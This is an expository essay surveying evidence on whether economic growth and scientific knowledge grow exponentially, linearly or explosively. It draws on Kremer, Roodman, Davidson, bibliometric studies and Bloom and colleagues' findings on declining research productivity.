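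But growth must have accelerated at some point. Romer calculated that if income had grown 2% a year since the year 1000, it would have started too low to live on. Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, a review of Davidson's report, credits the economist Lant Pritchett with the same argument. Maddison put the world's average income in 1820 at $712. If it had been growing 2% a year, it would have been at the $400 subsistence level only 29 years earlier.

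### How population could speed up its own growth

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains the acceleration as a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and output feeds more people. In his simplest model the amount of land is fixed, and output is

Y = A · P^(2/3)

where A is technology and P is population. The exponent of two thirds leaves one third for land, which Kremer considers a generous estimate. Output per person is therefore A / P^(1/3), so it falls as the land becomes more crowded.

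Following Malthus, Kremer assumes that people have more surviving children whenever income is above subsistence, until crowding brings income back down. Income is then constant in the long run, and population is proportional to the cube of technology, A³, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

He also assumes that each person is equally likely to invent something, however many other people there are. Because ideas are nonrival, everyone can use each invention. If technology grows at the rate g · P, where g measures how inventive each person is, then

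growth rate of population = 3g · P

If the growth rate of a population is proportional to its size, and 100 million people increase by 0.05% a year, then 200 million increase by 0.1%. At that pace, population would become infinite at a finite date. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot extended a similar curve and, presumably in jest, gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026.

This version of the model assumes that φ is 1, as Romer did, but growth can also accelerate when φ is lower. In general, the growth rate of population is proportional to P raised to the power 1 − (1−φ)/3. If φ is 0, each person adds a constant amount to technology, but the growth rate still rises in proportion to P^(2/3) because the number of people grows. World output could therefore have accelerated for thousands of years without any individual becoming a better inventor.

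If φ is −2, close to the value implied by the data of Bloom and colleagues, the power is zero and population grows only exponentially. This result depends heavily on land's share in production. When Kremer adds capital to the model and lowers land's share to a tenth, the power is 0.7 even with φ at −2, so growth still accelerates.

### Kremer's two tests

Kremer compared population growth in 37 periods since one million BC with the population at the start of each. Growth averaged less than 0.001% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. It reached 2% in the 1960s. In his basic regression, each additional billion people was associated with an extra 0.52 percentage points of yearly growth, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model requires. The largest deviations before modern times came from disasters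 such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests.

A regression like this can fit well just because population and its growth rate both rose after 1750. Kremer therefore repeated it on shorter samples, giving more weight to longer periods. The relationship was statistically significant in every sample that ended after 4000 BC, but this result is only as reliable as the ancient population estimates.

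Kremer's second test depends less on those estimates. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut several regions off from one another. If the regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones would have had more inventors and progressed faster. Kremer compared the regions as they were around 1500, when European voyages restored contact.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
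|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World was the most advanced, and the Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even boomerangs and bone needles. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea had isolated them. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to population, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120.

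Five regions are a small sample, though, and they differed in other ways. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have had more plants and animals suitable for domestication than Australia, which might explain why Australians did not take up farming. The ranking is also weak evidence of how strong the effect of population was, since any positive effect would tend to produce the same order. When Kremer used his model to predict actual densities, his figure for the Americas was only about a sixth of the estimate in the table.

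### How the loop broke

Kremer's simplest model assumes that population adjusts immediately to new technology. In his fuller version, the number of children people can have is limited, so once technology improves fast enough, population cannot keep up and income rises. Beyond a certain income, people choose to have fewer children. This change is part of the demographic transition, which Davidson dates to about 1880 in developed countries. From then on, higher output raised incomes but no longer increased the population.

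At the 2019 population of 7.6 billion, Kremer's fitted line gives population growth of about 4% a year, but the actual rate was about 1%.

The transition explains why growth at the frontier stopped accelerating, but not why it then stayed close to 2% a year. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at a steady rate. Ideas from abroad and a rising share of workers in research could have offset the slower population growth, as in Charles Jones's semi-endogenous model. Davidson considers models of that kind the best explanation of the past century. Since population growth is slowing, they imply that growth in output per person will slow too, unless something such as AI restores the loop.

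### One accelerating curve

Roodman tested whether a single equation could describe the whole record of world output. Leaving out random shocks, it is

growth rate of output = s · Y^B + δ

where s and δ are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential, and if B is positive, it is explosive. Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so doubling the size of the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half. The data clearly rejected the exponential version. In simulations that started from the economy of 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047.

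Roodman does not expect infinite output. He treats the result as a sign that the equation leaves out something that will eventually matter, such as natural resources, and that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

The equation also fits some periods badly. Growth was faster than it predicts during the Industrial Revolution and has been slower since 1960. Davidson notes that the equation's median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7%, more than twice the usual rate in recent years.

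The equation fits output per person much worse than total output. When Roodman fitted it to output per person, the median simulation became infinite before 6600 BC. Actual output per person barely changed for thousands of years and then rose quickly, and the equation cannot reproduce both. The evidence for smooth acceleration therefore comes mainly from total output, which for most of history depended on the number of people.

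### Separate jumps

Growth may instead have jumped once or twice, with little acceleration in between. Robin Hanson described world output as a series of exponential phases, each much faster than the last. Philippon describes a similar pattern on a shorter timescale, with productivity growing linearly between breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined the data behind the smooth version, including archaeological estimates he believed economists had not used. He found almost no evidence that the modern acceleration continued an older trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

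Small revisions to these figures can reverse the result. In Kremer's main data, population grew faster between the years 1 and 1500 (0.06% a year) than in the preceding ten thousand years (0.04%). But he also lists estimates by the demographer John Durand, with midpoints of 300 million people in the year 1 and 510 million in 1500. If those midpoints are right and there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC, growth slowed slightly, from 0.043% to 0.035% a year.

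In a reply to Garfinkel, Paul Christiano accepted that the data for the years 1 to 1500 were too unreliable to show acceleration. He still preferred smooth acceleration to a series of exponential phases, partly because the series has more adjustable numbers and should fit better for that reason alone. He also argued that growth clearly kept accelerating after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel's alternative can allow for this if the jump between phases lasted several centuries, but a jump that slow is hard to distinguish from smooth acceleration.

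The two explanations are compatible. Davidson thinks that the population loop probably mattered throughout history and that something else also changed around the Industrial Revolution.

### Whether growth could jump again

Davidson uses this history to argue that much faster growth is possible. In Roodman's data, world output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The growth rate has risen tenfold twice, and Davidson concludes that economists should not dismiss a third tenfold rise, to 30%, just because it would be unprecedented.

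Benjamin Jones agrees that growth accelerated but objects to measuring the acceleration as a ratio, because the ratio can be almost anything when the starting rate is close to zero. A rise to 3% is tenfold from 0.3%, a hundredfold from 0.03%, and infinite from zero, but in each case growth increases by about 3 percentage points. He therefore takes history as evidence that growth can rise by 3 points, but not that it can rise by another 27, to 30% a year. At that rate, output per person would increase about 700-fold in 25 years, whereas he estimates that income in the United States has so far reached about 100 times the subsistence level.

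Davidson replied that someone in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out growth of 3%, and would have been wrong. He also suggested counting only growth rates that lasted through several doublings of output, which excludes a starting rate of zero. But the ratio still depends on which earlier period is chosen. Growth since 1913 has been about 30 times as fast as between the years 1 and 1700, and about 80 times as fast as in the ten thousand years before that.

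The timing of the earlier increases also weakens the case for extending the pattern. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the time had shrunk by the same factor again, the third would have taken about 40 years, and growth would have reached 30% a year in the 1940s. Instead, world output grew by an average of just under 5% a year between 1950 and 1970 and about 3.5% a year from then until 2019.

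### How long exponential growth could last

Even growth of 2% a year becomes implausible if it continues long enough. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky calculated that it would multiply the world economy by about 3 × 10^70 in 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes a similar calculation by Hanson and reports similar limits from energy and computation.

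The result hardly depends on the exact numbers. At 1% a year, the economy would reach the same size in about 16,400 years, only slightly longer than the time since people began farming. Linear growth avoids the problem, since an economy that adds 2% of today's size every year would be only 165 times as large after 8,200 years.

Some readers replied that people can create more value without using more material, an objection that Karnofsky took up in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. The objection is partly right, because GDP measures the value of goods and services, and a better song or medicine may need no more atoms than a worse one. People also won't run out of designs to try, since a few hundred ingredients can be combined in more ways than there are atoms in the galaxy.

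But for exponential growth to continue, the value obtained from each atom would also have to grow exponentially. If every atom in the galaxy became part of a human body, which contains nearly 10^28 atoms, there would be roughly 10^42 people. For total output to have grown by 2% a year, each person would need an income about 10^38 times today's average. It is hard to imagine how one person's life could become that much more valuable without using any matter outside their body.

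Better designs cannot provide unlimited value either, if people's preferences stay the same. A finite amount of matter and energy can be arranged in only a finite number of distinguishable ways, and one of those must be the best. Measured GDP might keep rising, because statisticians compare each year with the one before and link the results, so a long series of small changes in taste and fashion could count as growth. Measured GDP would then no longer track how much better off people were.

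The limit is too distant to help with forecasts for this century, in which 2% growth would multiply output only about sevenfold. But it means exponential growth cannot be a permanent law, and the past gives little reason to think it is one. A constant percentage rate does not fit world output before 1900, Roodman's accelerating curve does not fit it well after 1960, and Philippon's straight lines need breaks to fit the data. Steady frontier growth of 2% a year since 1900 has doubled output per person only about three and a half times.

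## Counts of papers, concepts and discoveries

GDP is a poor guide to how fast knowledge has grown, because many other things affect GDP. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure knowledge directly by counting papers, the concepts in their titles, the citations between them, or discoveries such as new chemical elements. The number of papers has grown exponentially for about three centuries. Measures of what the papers contain have mostly shown growth closer to linear, but this is partly a result of how the measures work.

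### The growth of the scientific literature

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price pioneered this kind of counting. Price (1951), in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, added up the entries in *Physics Abstracts*, a journal that summarises new physics papers. Between the world wars, the total grew exponentially, doubling every ten or eleven years. At any point in that period, physicists could have matched all the earlier literature in about 16 years by continuing to publish at that year's rate.

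He also counted papers on a narrower subject, the mathematical theory of determinants and matrices. Starting from one paper in 1760, the total doubled about every 12 years until 1880. After that, mathematicians added a roughly constant number of papers each year. Price suggested that a field grows exponentially while it attracts more and more researchers, then linearly once the research front has moved to other fields. Science as a whole can therefore keep growing exponentially while one field after another slows down, as long as new fields keep opening.

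*Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (Price, 1965) reported that the numbers of scientific papers and researchers had doubled every 10 to 15 years since Newton's time, a nearly millionfold increase. Price explained this growth by the way papers lead to other papers. The average paper was cited about once a year, and a new paper cited about 12 others, so every 12 existing papers led to one new paper a year, which implies growth of about 8% a year.

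Price did not expect such growth to last. He thought that the richest countries had begun to run short of researchers and money around 1950, and that this growth would largely end there within 30 to 45 years. The number of journals, one of his measures, did fall far short of the old trend. His curve pointed to a million journals by 2000, but there were only about 40,000 in the 1990s (Goodstein 1994, *The Big Crunch*).

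The number of papers has kept growing, though estimates of the rate vary widely. Bornmann and Mutz (2014), in *Growth rates of modern science*, made two estimates from the Web of Science, a large database of scientific publications. They first counted 38.5 million publications from 1980 to 2012, and found that the number published each year grew by about 3% annually, doubling every 24 years. They then grouped the 756 million references in those publications by the year the cited work was published. By this measure, growth was less than 1% a year until about 1750, 2–3% until the period between the world wars, and about 8% from then until around 2000.

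Over a century, 3% growth multiplies the literature by 19 and 8% growth multiplies it by about 2,200. Counts of cited references exaggerate growth because scientists mostly cite recent work, so older papers are undercounted. Publication counts depend on databases whose coverage is incomplete and changes over time. Bornmann and Mutz cite a study which found that the number of articles in the Web of Science rose by 34% between 2000 and 2008. About half of that increase reflected the growth of science, and the rest came from the database adding journals it had previously left out.

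A later study, *Growth rates of modern science* by Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), combined four databases, the oldest of which goes back to the seventeenth century. The cumulative number of publications grew by 4.1% a year on average and doubled every 17 years. An exponential curve fitted the whole literature better than one that levels off, but a series of exponential phases with different growth rates fitted much better than either. British GDP grew only slightly more slowly than British publications in the study, but the GDP figures include inflation, so the comparison is weak evidence about real output.

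None of these counts adjusts for how much knowledge a paper contains. Researchers can publish one finding as several short papers, so twice as many papers could contain twice as much knowledge or about the same knowledge in smaller pieces.

### Counting concepts in titles

Staša Milojević, an information scientist, tried to measure the range of topics that scientists study separately from the number of papers they write. In *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (2015), she extracted phrases such as "scanning tunneling microscopy" from the titles of articles, leaving out general words such as "study" and "method". She then took samples of exactly 10,000 phrases, each from about 3,000 articles, and counted the different phrases in each sample. A sample with 5,000 different phrases has more repetition than one with 8,000. She calls this count the cognitive extent of the literature.

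Because every sample is the same size, publishing more papers on the same topics does not raise the count. Milojević applied the method to 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine. Over the periods she studied, the yearly number of papers rose a hundredfold to a thousandfold, while cognitive extent grew roughly linearly and only a few-fold. During the Second World War, the number of physics papers fell by four fifths, but the papers covered as wide a range of topics as before. In the 1970s, the number of physics papers stopped growing for a time, while their cognitive extent grew faster than ever.

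The method can detect small changes in subject matter. Replacing 1–2% of a sample of astronomy articles with articles from another field visibly changed the count. An unexplained spike in the count for 1963 led Milojević to discover that the database had listed 46 medical articles from the *Lancet* under the *Astrophysical Journal*.

Milojević's later essay *Quantifying the “cognitive extent” of science*, written for the OECD, applies the method to the entire Web of Science from 1900 to 2020. Cognitive extent again grew linearly, with the fastest increases just after the Second World War and after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. From 2004 it grew more slowly and in some years not at all, even though the number of papers kept doubling every 15 years. Physics, astronomy and biology continued to expand. Chemistry, engineering, agriculture and the earth sciences appeared to stagnate, and medicine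 had contracted since about 2009.

However, a sample of 10,000 phrases cannot contain more than 10,000 different ones, so this measure cannot grow exponentially for long. It can also make exponential growth look linear. Suppose a field has 5,000 concepts, all equally common in titles. A random sample of 10,000 phrases will contain about 4,300 of them. If the number of concepts doubles to 10,000, the sample will contain about 6,300, and if it doubles again to 20,000, about 7,900. The count rises by about 2,000 with the first doubling and 1,600 with the second.

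Milojević tested for this problem. Samples of 3,000 phrases understated the growth in diversity, but samples larger than 10,000 showed the same trend as samples of 10,000. The distortion in her data is therefore probably smaller than in the example, where all concepts are equally common. But the ceiling remains, and it matters more as the count rises.

The count also measures the variety of topics in one year, not the accumulated stock of knowledge. If every year's sample contained 7,000 different phrases, 500 of them new, the measure would stay flat even though scientists kept adding concepts. In her OECD essay, Milojević suggests treating cognitive extent as an indicator of how fast science advances. On that reading, its linear rise during the twentieth century means that knowledge grew faster than linearly, and its plateau since 2004 means that knowledge is still growing at a steady pace.

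Counts of categories give similar results and have similar weaknesses. *Growth Rates of Knowledge* (2022) reports that the number of Wikipedia articles has grown slightly more slowly than linearly, while the number of Wikipedia categories and of research fields in a large academic database has grown slightly faster. These counts depend on how finely editors and database designers divide a subject.

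### An index built from citations

Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) make the boldest claim about the growth of knowledge in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*. They analysed 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020, connected by 1.8 billion citations, and 7.6 million US patents from 1976 to 2020. Their measure, the knowledge quantification index, depends only on which papers cite which others.

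The first step is to calculate a "volume" for each paper, which represents the extent to which later work builds on it. A paper's volume is its number of citations plus a share of the volume of each paper that cites it. That share is the citing paper's volume divided by its number of references. Suppose six papers cite paper B, and nobody has cited those six. B's volume is 6. If B has two references, and one of them is paper A, which no other paper cites, then A's volume is 1 + 6/2 = 4.

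The second step compares each paper with the work it cites. For a paper with volume V and only one reference, whose volume is V_p, the contribution to the index is

(V / W) · log₂(V_p / V)

where W is the total number of citations in the network. A paper with several references has one such term for each of them, with its volume divided equally among the terms. Papers contribute most when a lot of later work builds on them and they themselves build on work that is even more influential. The sum over all papers equals the difference between two measures of information, one that ignores how the papers are connected and one that takes it into account. Kang and colleagues interpret this difference as the uncertainty that scientists have removed by organising their findings.

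The index covers every year from 1920 for publications and from 1990 for patents. A straight line fitted both series better than an exponential curve, although the number of publications grew exponentially. About 9% of publications accounted for 91% of the index total.

Kang and colleagues split the publications into 19 disciplines and 292 narrower subjects and found that growth was usually linear, but that its slope sometimes changed abruptly. These changes tended to occur when a field had produced a highly disruptive paper, meaning one that later papers cite without also citing the work it was based on. They argue that people have mistaken the rapid growth around such breakthroughs for a lasting exponential trend. But as with Philippon's straight lines for productivity, the overall trend can still curve upwards if each line is steeper than the last. Both measures are also calculated from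 the same citations, so the link with disruptive papers is weaker confirmation than it seems.

A more serious problem is that the index would rise slowly and almost linearly even if citations had nothing to do with knowledge. Fu, Kang and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Exploring the Disproportion Between Scientific Productivity and Knowledge Amount*, though they saw it as an explanation of their findings and not as a problem. They imagined a literature in which each new paper cites m earlier ones at random, with a preference for papers that already have many citations. After several approximations, they found that the total index grows roughly as

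(size of the network)^(1/(m+1))

They put m at about 10, which makes the exponent 1/11. Doubling the number of papers then raises the index by only 6.5%, and a thousandfold increase doesn't double it.

If the literature grows by 4.1% a year, this formula implies that the index grows by just under 0.4% a year. This growth is exponential, but so slow that it would be hard to tell from a straight line. Over a century the index would rise by 44%, and halfway through it would be less than 2% below a straight line between its first and last values. The papers in this imaginary literature have no content, so the real index's nearly straight path is not good evidence that knowledge grows linearly. The real index may still contain more information than the imaginary one, because real scientists do not cite at random.

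The changes in slope could also come from citation habits. Fu and colleagues argued that the index grows faster once the average number of references per paper passes a threshold that depends on the size of the field. If that is right, a field could appear to have a breakthrough only because its authors began to write longer reference lists.

The index is better at identifying important researchers. In computer science, Fu and colleagues found 71 of the 74 winners of the Turing Award, the field's most prestigious prize, among the top 10,000 of more than six million authors. But a good ranking does not show that the total is on the right scale. Squaring every author's score would leave the ranking unchanged, but the total could grow at a very different rate.

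Kang and colleagues also looked for evidence that does not depend on citations. They collected 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 and measured how long each had taken from formulation to proof. The average time showed no significant trend, which they took as a sign that knowledge grows at a steady pace. But the average could stay flat even while the number of proofs grew exponentially, for example if each proof took 40 years and mathematicians proved twice as many conjectures every decade.

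### First-rate results and the logarithm of effort

If most papers add little, the number of important results may grow more slowly than the literature. In *Scientific Progress* (1978), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed that the number of first-rate results, F, rises with the logarithm of the total number of results, Q:

F = δ · log Q

where δ is a constant. Going from 1,000 results to 10,000 then yields as many new first-rate results as going from 10,000 to 100,000. If the total grows exponentially, first-rate results arrive at a constant rate. Science must therefore keep expanding by a constant percentage just to maintain a steady flow of major discoveries.

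Price had made a similar conjecture in 1965. He thought it was about as difficult for a scientist to go from one paper to two as from 100 to 200, so the logarithm of the number of papers might be a better measure of achievement than the number itself. He compared this to psychologists' finding that a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. Counting papers can't test his conjecture, because it only changes the unit in which achievement is measured.

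Rescher's law can be tested if someone identifies the first-rate work separately. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) does this for nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, comparing the number of people working in each field with the number of first-rate contributors. The data generally supported the law, and the results were similar in both disciplines. As Rescher had predicted, the number of contributors grew more slowly at higher standards of quality.

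In the early phases of both disciplines, however, first-rate contributions grew more like the square root of the total. When the total grows from 10,000 to a million, its logarithm (to base 10) goes from 4 to 6, but its square root goes from 100 to 1,000. If the total doubles every 15 years, first-rate work under a square-root law would double every 30 years, which is still exponential growth. So the linear growth that Rescher described may apply only to mature disciplines.

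The returns also fluctuated strongly, which Wagner-Döbler attributed to cycles in scientific progress. In mathematics, they diminished when he counted first-rate contributors, but were constant or even increasing over the same century when he counted new formulas, theorems and axioms.

Any list of first-rate contributors also depends on who compiles it. If historians of mathematics name only the few leading figures of each generation, their list will grow slowly however much mathematicians achieve.

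### Mammals, elements and minor planets

Some discoveries are easier to count because everyone agrees on what they are. In *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, Arbesman (2009) examined mammal species, chemical elements and minor planets (mostly asteroids). He used size to estimate how easy each was to discover, assuming that large mammals and asteroids are easier to find than small ones, and light elements easier than heavy ones. He fitted an exponential decline to the average ease of the discoveries made each year.

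| Discoveries | Period | Measure of ease | Time for ease to halve | Variation explained by the curve | Total number discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor planets | 1802–2008 | Diameter | 28 years | 93% | Nearly exponential |
| Mammal species | 1760–2003 | Body weight | 27 years | 31% | Roughly linear, about 250 a decade |
| Chemical elements | 1669–2006 | 1 / atomic weight | 93 years | 35% | Roughly linear, about 4 a decade |

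Arbesman describes the rate of discovery as the product of scientific effort and the ease of discovery. If effort grows by 2.5% a year while ease falls by 2.5%, scientists make the same number of discoveries every year and the total grows linearly. If effort grows faster than ease declines, the total can grow exponentially, as it has for minor planets. But he did not measure the effort in any of these searches. He also defines the product as the number of discoveries per year, but tests it by fitting it to the cumulative number of mammal species discovered.

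Size is only a rough guide to how hard something is to discover. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) contrasts phosphorus, which one man found in urine in the 1670s, with element 117, which required a particle accelerator, a specially made isotope of calcium and a worldwide team of theorists. An atom of element 117 is about nine times as heavy as an atom of phosphorus, so by Arbesman's measure it was only nine times as hard to discover. The difference in effort was surely far greater. In an interview for Decoding the Heavens' *The father of scientometrics* (2010), Arbesman said that finding a slightly heavier element can take orders of magnitude more effort, which is plausible but not shown by his data.

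For mammals, the decline in size may also partly reflect which species were left to find. Most mammals are small, as Arbesman points out, so even a random search would find many small ones. A count also gives every discovery the same weight. Ceres, the first minor planet discovered, was so large that astronomers initially took it for a planet, but it adds no more to the total than each of the tiny asteroids they have found since.

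### Why returns might be logarithmic

Slate Star Codex argues that we should expect constant progress from exponentially rising effort. Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, explains why this might be so. He imagines a field of many separate problems whose difficulties are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, so that as many problems take between 10 and 100 days as between 100 and 1,000. He also assumes that harder problems are no more valuable, on average, than easier ones.

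Suppose researchers solve the easiest problems first. Let D₀ be the difficulty of the easiest problem, and let k be the number of problems in each range over which difficulty rises 2.7-fold (a factor of e). By the time researchers have solved everything up to difficulty D, the number of solved problems is

N = k · ln(D / D₀)

There are about k/D problems per unit of difficulty around D, and each costs D to solve. Each extra unit of difficulty therefore adds k to the total cost, which comes to

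R = k · (D − D₀)

Combining the two equations gives

N = k · ln(1 + R / (k·D₀))

Once R is large, each doubling of total resources solves about 0.69 × k more problems. If total resources grow exponentially, the number of solved problems grows linearly. If yearly resources stay constant, the number grows only with the logarithm of time.

One of Cotton-Barratt's examples has 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. The easiest takes 1 unit of work. Researchers who start with the easiest can solve 49 problems with 200 units, 62 with 400, 76 with 800 and 90 with 1,600. Each doubling of work adds about 14 solved problems, until the problems run out shortly after 2,600 units.

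In practice, researchers do not know in advance which problems are easiest. Cotton-Barratt therefore considers two extremes. If researchers know everything about the problems, they choose those with the highest benefit relative to the resources they require, and returns are still roughly logarithmic as long as the benefits vary less than the resources required. If researchers know nothing, they work on all the problems at once, and the benefit of an additional unit of resources falls somewhat more slowly than under logarithmic returns. In the example, doubling resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units cuts this benefit by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems instead of 100, the factor is 1.9.

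The result depends on how difficulty is distributed across problems. If there were as many problems of difficulty 10 to 20 as of difficulty 20 to 30, and so on, the number of problems up to difficulty D would be proportional to D, and solving them all would take resources proportional to D². The number of solved problems would then rise with the square root of resources, as first-rate work did in the early phases of mathematics and physics, and exponentially growing resources would produce exponentially growing discoveries. A young field might contain many problems of similar, moderate difficulty, while researchers in an older one have to move on to problems orders of magnitude harder. This would explain Wagner-Döbler's finding, but nobody has measured how difficult the problems are in either field.

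The model also treats difficulty as fixed, whereas discoveries can make other problems easier. For example, a better telescope reduces the work needed to find the next thousand asteroids. Solutions can also raise new questions, and Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of questions people study usually grows as a field develops. He expects logarithmic returns mainly in the middle of a field's history.

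### Discoveries and economic value

Output can grow exponentially even if the number of discoveries grows linearly, as long as each discovery raises productivity by the same percentage. In Cotton-Barratt's model, the average benefit of a solved problem could be either a fixed percentage of output or a fixed amount.

The total value of discoveries may also depend on a small number of them. Price estimated that in a country with a million publishing scientists, about 1,000 would produce half of the papers and probably 70–80% of the important content. A count that gives every paper the same weight would therefore understate their contribution.

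The timing of these measures does not match that of productivity growth very well either. Cognitive extent in physics grew fastest in the 1970s, but US TFP growth slowed sharply after 1973. Cognitive extent across all of science plateaued from 2004, shortly before TFP growth slowed again, which fits better. But a single coincidence is weak evidence of a connection, and businesses often take decades to use scientific discoveries, so we should not expect the two to slow at the same time.

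If counts of discoveries grew linearly while economic output grew exponentially, this would show only that the number of discoveries and their economic value can grow at different rates. Useful knowledge might still not grow linearly, because the value of a discovery can change long afterwards. Chemists have counted silicon as one element since the 1820s, but it became far more valuable once engineers learned to make transistors from it.

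## Research effort compared with results in technologies and firms

Counts of discoveries leave out how much work each discovery took. Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with results for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the whole US economy. In most cases, technologies kept improving at a fairly steady rate only because researchers put in far more effort. Clancy, who reviewed the debate in an essay for the OECD, found considerable agreement about this pattern. Economists disagree about what causes it and whether it means ideas have become harder to find.

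### Counting researchers

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the percentage growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of such people the money could have hired. In Clancy's example, an industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. The industry has 1,000 effective researchers in both years.

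This method counts equipment as well as salaries, and it gives less weight to less able researchers if they earn less. It also allows a fair test of Romer's assumption that constant research effort produces exponential growth. As an economy gets richer, the same share of its income pays for more equipment. If economists adjusted research spending only for consumer prices, research productivity would appear to fall even where Romer's assumption was true.

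But graduates' incomes may understate growth in the cost of researchers. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, so the pay of equally good researchers may have risen faster than average graduate pay. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues add one percentage point a year to wage growth in the paper's *Online Appendix* (2019). Research productivity in the US economy then falls by 4.1% a year instead of about 5%.

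### Chips, crops and the whole economy

The table gives the main results from the 2017 version of the paper. Where the table shows a range, the two figures come from a broad and a narrow definition of research. For crops, the narrow definition covers only work on seeds and the broad one adds crop protection. For diseases, the narrow definition counts published clinical trials and the broad one counts all medical papers on the disease.

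| Area | Period | Measure of results | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | Percentage growth in transistors per chip | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | Percentage growth in yield | 5- to 23-fold | 12- to 52-fold |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | Percentage growth in yield | 7- to 23-fold | 6- to 19-fold |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | Percentage growth in yield | 1.7- to 11-fold | None to 4-fold |
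| Wheat | 1969–2009 | Percentage growth in yield | 2- to 6-fold | 4- to 12-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | Number approved each year | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Cancer | 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 3.5- to 14-fold | 1.2- to 5-fold |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 6- to 16-fold | 8- to 23-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | 5- to 24-fold | 5- to 25-fold |
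| US economy | 1930s–2000s | Percentage growth in TFP | 23-fold | 41-fold |

The first row concerns Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues assumed that this rate stayed constant and added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. Research effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell 18-fold. The decline is only eightfold if each firm's spending is weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and 26-fold under the broadest definition. Clancy cites an objection by Kressel, another contributor to the OECD book, that chipmakers also do a lot of research on other goals, such as energy efficiency.

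Yields of the four crops grew by about 1.5% a year on average, but the trends differed by crop. Growth in corn yields slowed by more than half while research increased. Growth in cotton yields nearly tripled, and research productivity for cotton rose under the broad definition. These are average yields on real farms, so they also depend on the weather and on farmers' choice of seeds.

For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. They got similar results when they counted full-time researchers instead. Research productivity fell 41-fold because effort rose 23-fold while growth in total factor productivity slowed by a factor of less than two. At this rate of decline, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to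 keep growing at the same pace.

Research productivity also fell for economy-wide TFP, which is relevant to an objection by Guzey and Rischel that Clancy summarises. They argue that studying each product separately is misleading because technology advances mainly through new kinds of products. For instance, people invented cars instead of breeding faster horses. TFP should reflect the invention of cars as well as improvements to them. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that research on new kinds of products could have remained as productive as before if all the additional researchers had worked on improving existing ones, but they consider this unlikely in a growing economy.

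### Growth in individual firms

Bloom and colleagues also studied publicly traded US firms between 1980 and 2015. They measured results by growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker, and left out decades in which a firm shrank. Among the 469 firms whose sales they could follow across three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold on average, while research productivity fell 9.2-fold. When they included firms with little or no growth, and treated them as growing 1% a year, the decline was slightly smaller, at 7.9-fold. Clancy reports that Boeing and Hünermund found similar declines in China and Germany.

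Growth in sales is a weak measure of new ideas. A young firm with a successful product may grow by 30% a year at first and then slow down as it runs out of new customers. Its research productivity would then fall by this measure, even if its researchers were as inventive as ever. Individual firms also differed widely from the averages. Research productivity rose in 12% of the firms followed for three decades and was roughly constant in only 4%.

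### Percentages and absolute amounts

DeLong asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark, and his question applies to most of these cases. In Clancy's example, US corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre every year between 1980 and 2008, while total agricultural research stayed roughly constant. Research productivity therefore fell by about a third when measured by the percentage growth in yields, but it did not fall when measured by the bushels added per acre.

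The absolute gain per researcher equals the percentage gain per researcher multiplied by the current level of the technology. Measuring absolute instead of percentage gains therefore divides the decline by the same factor as the technology has improved.

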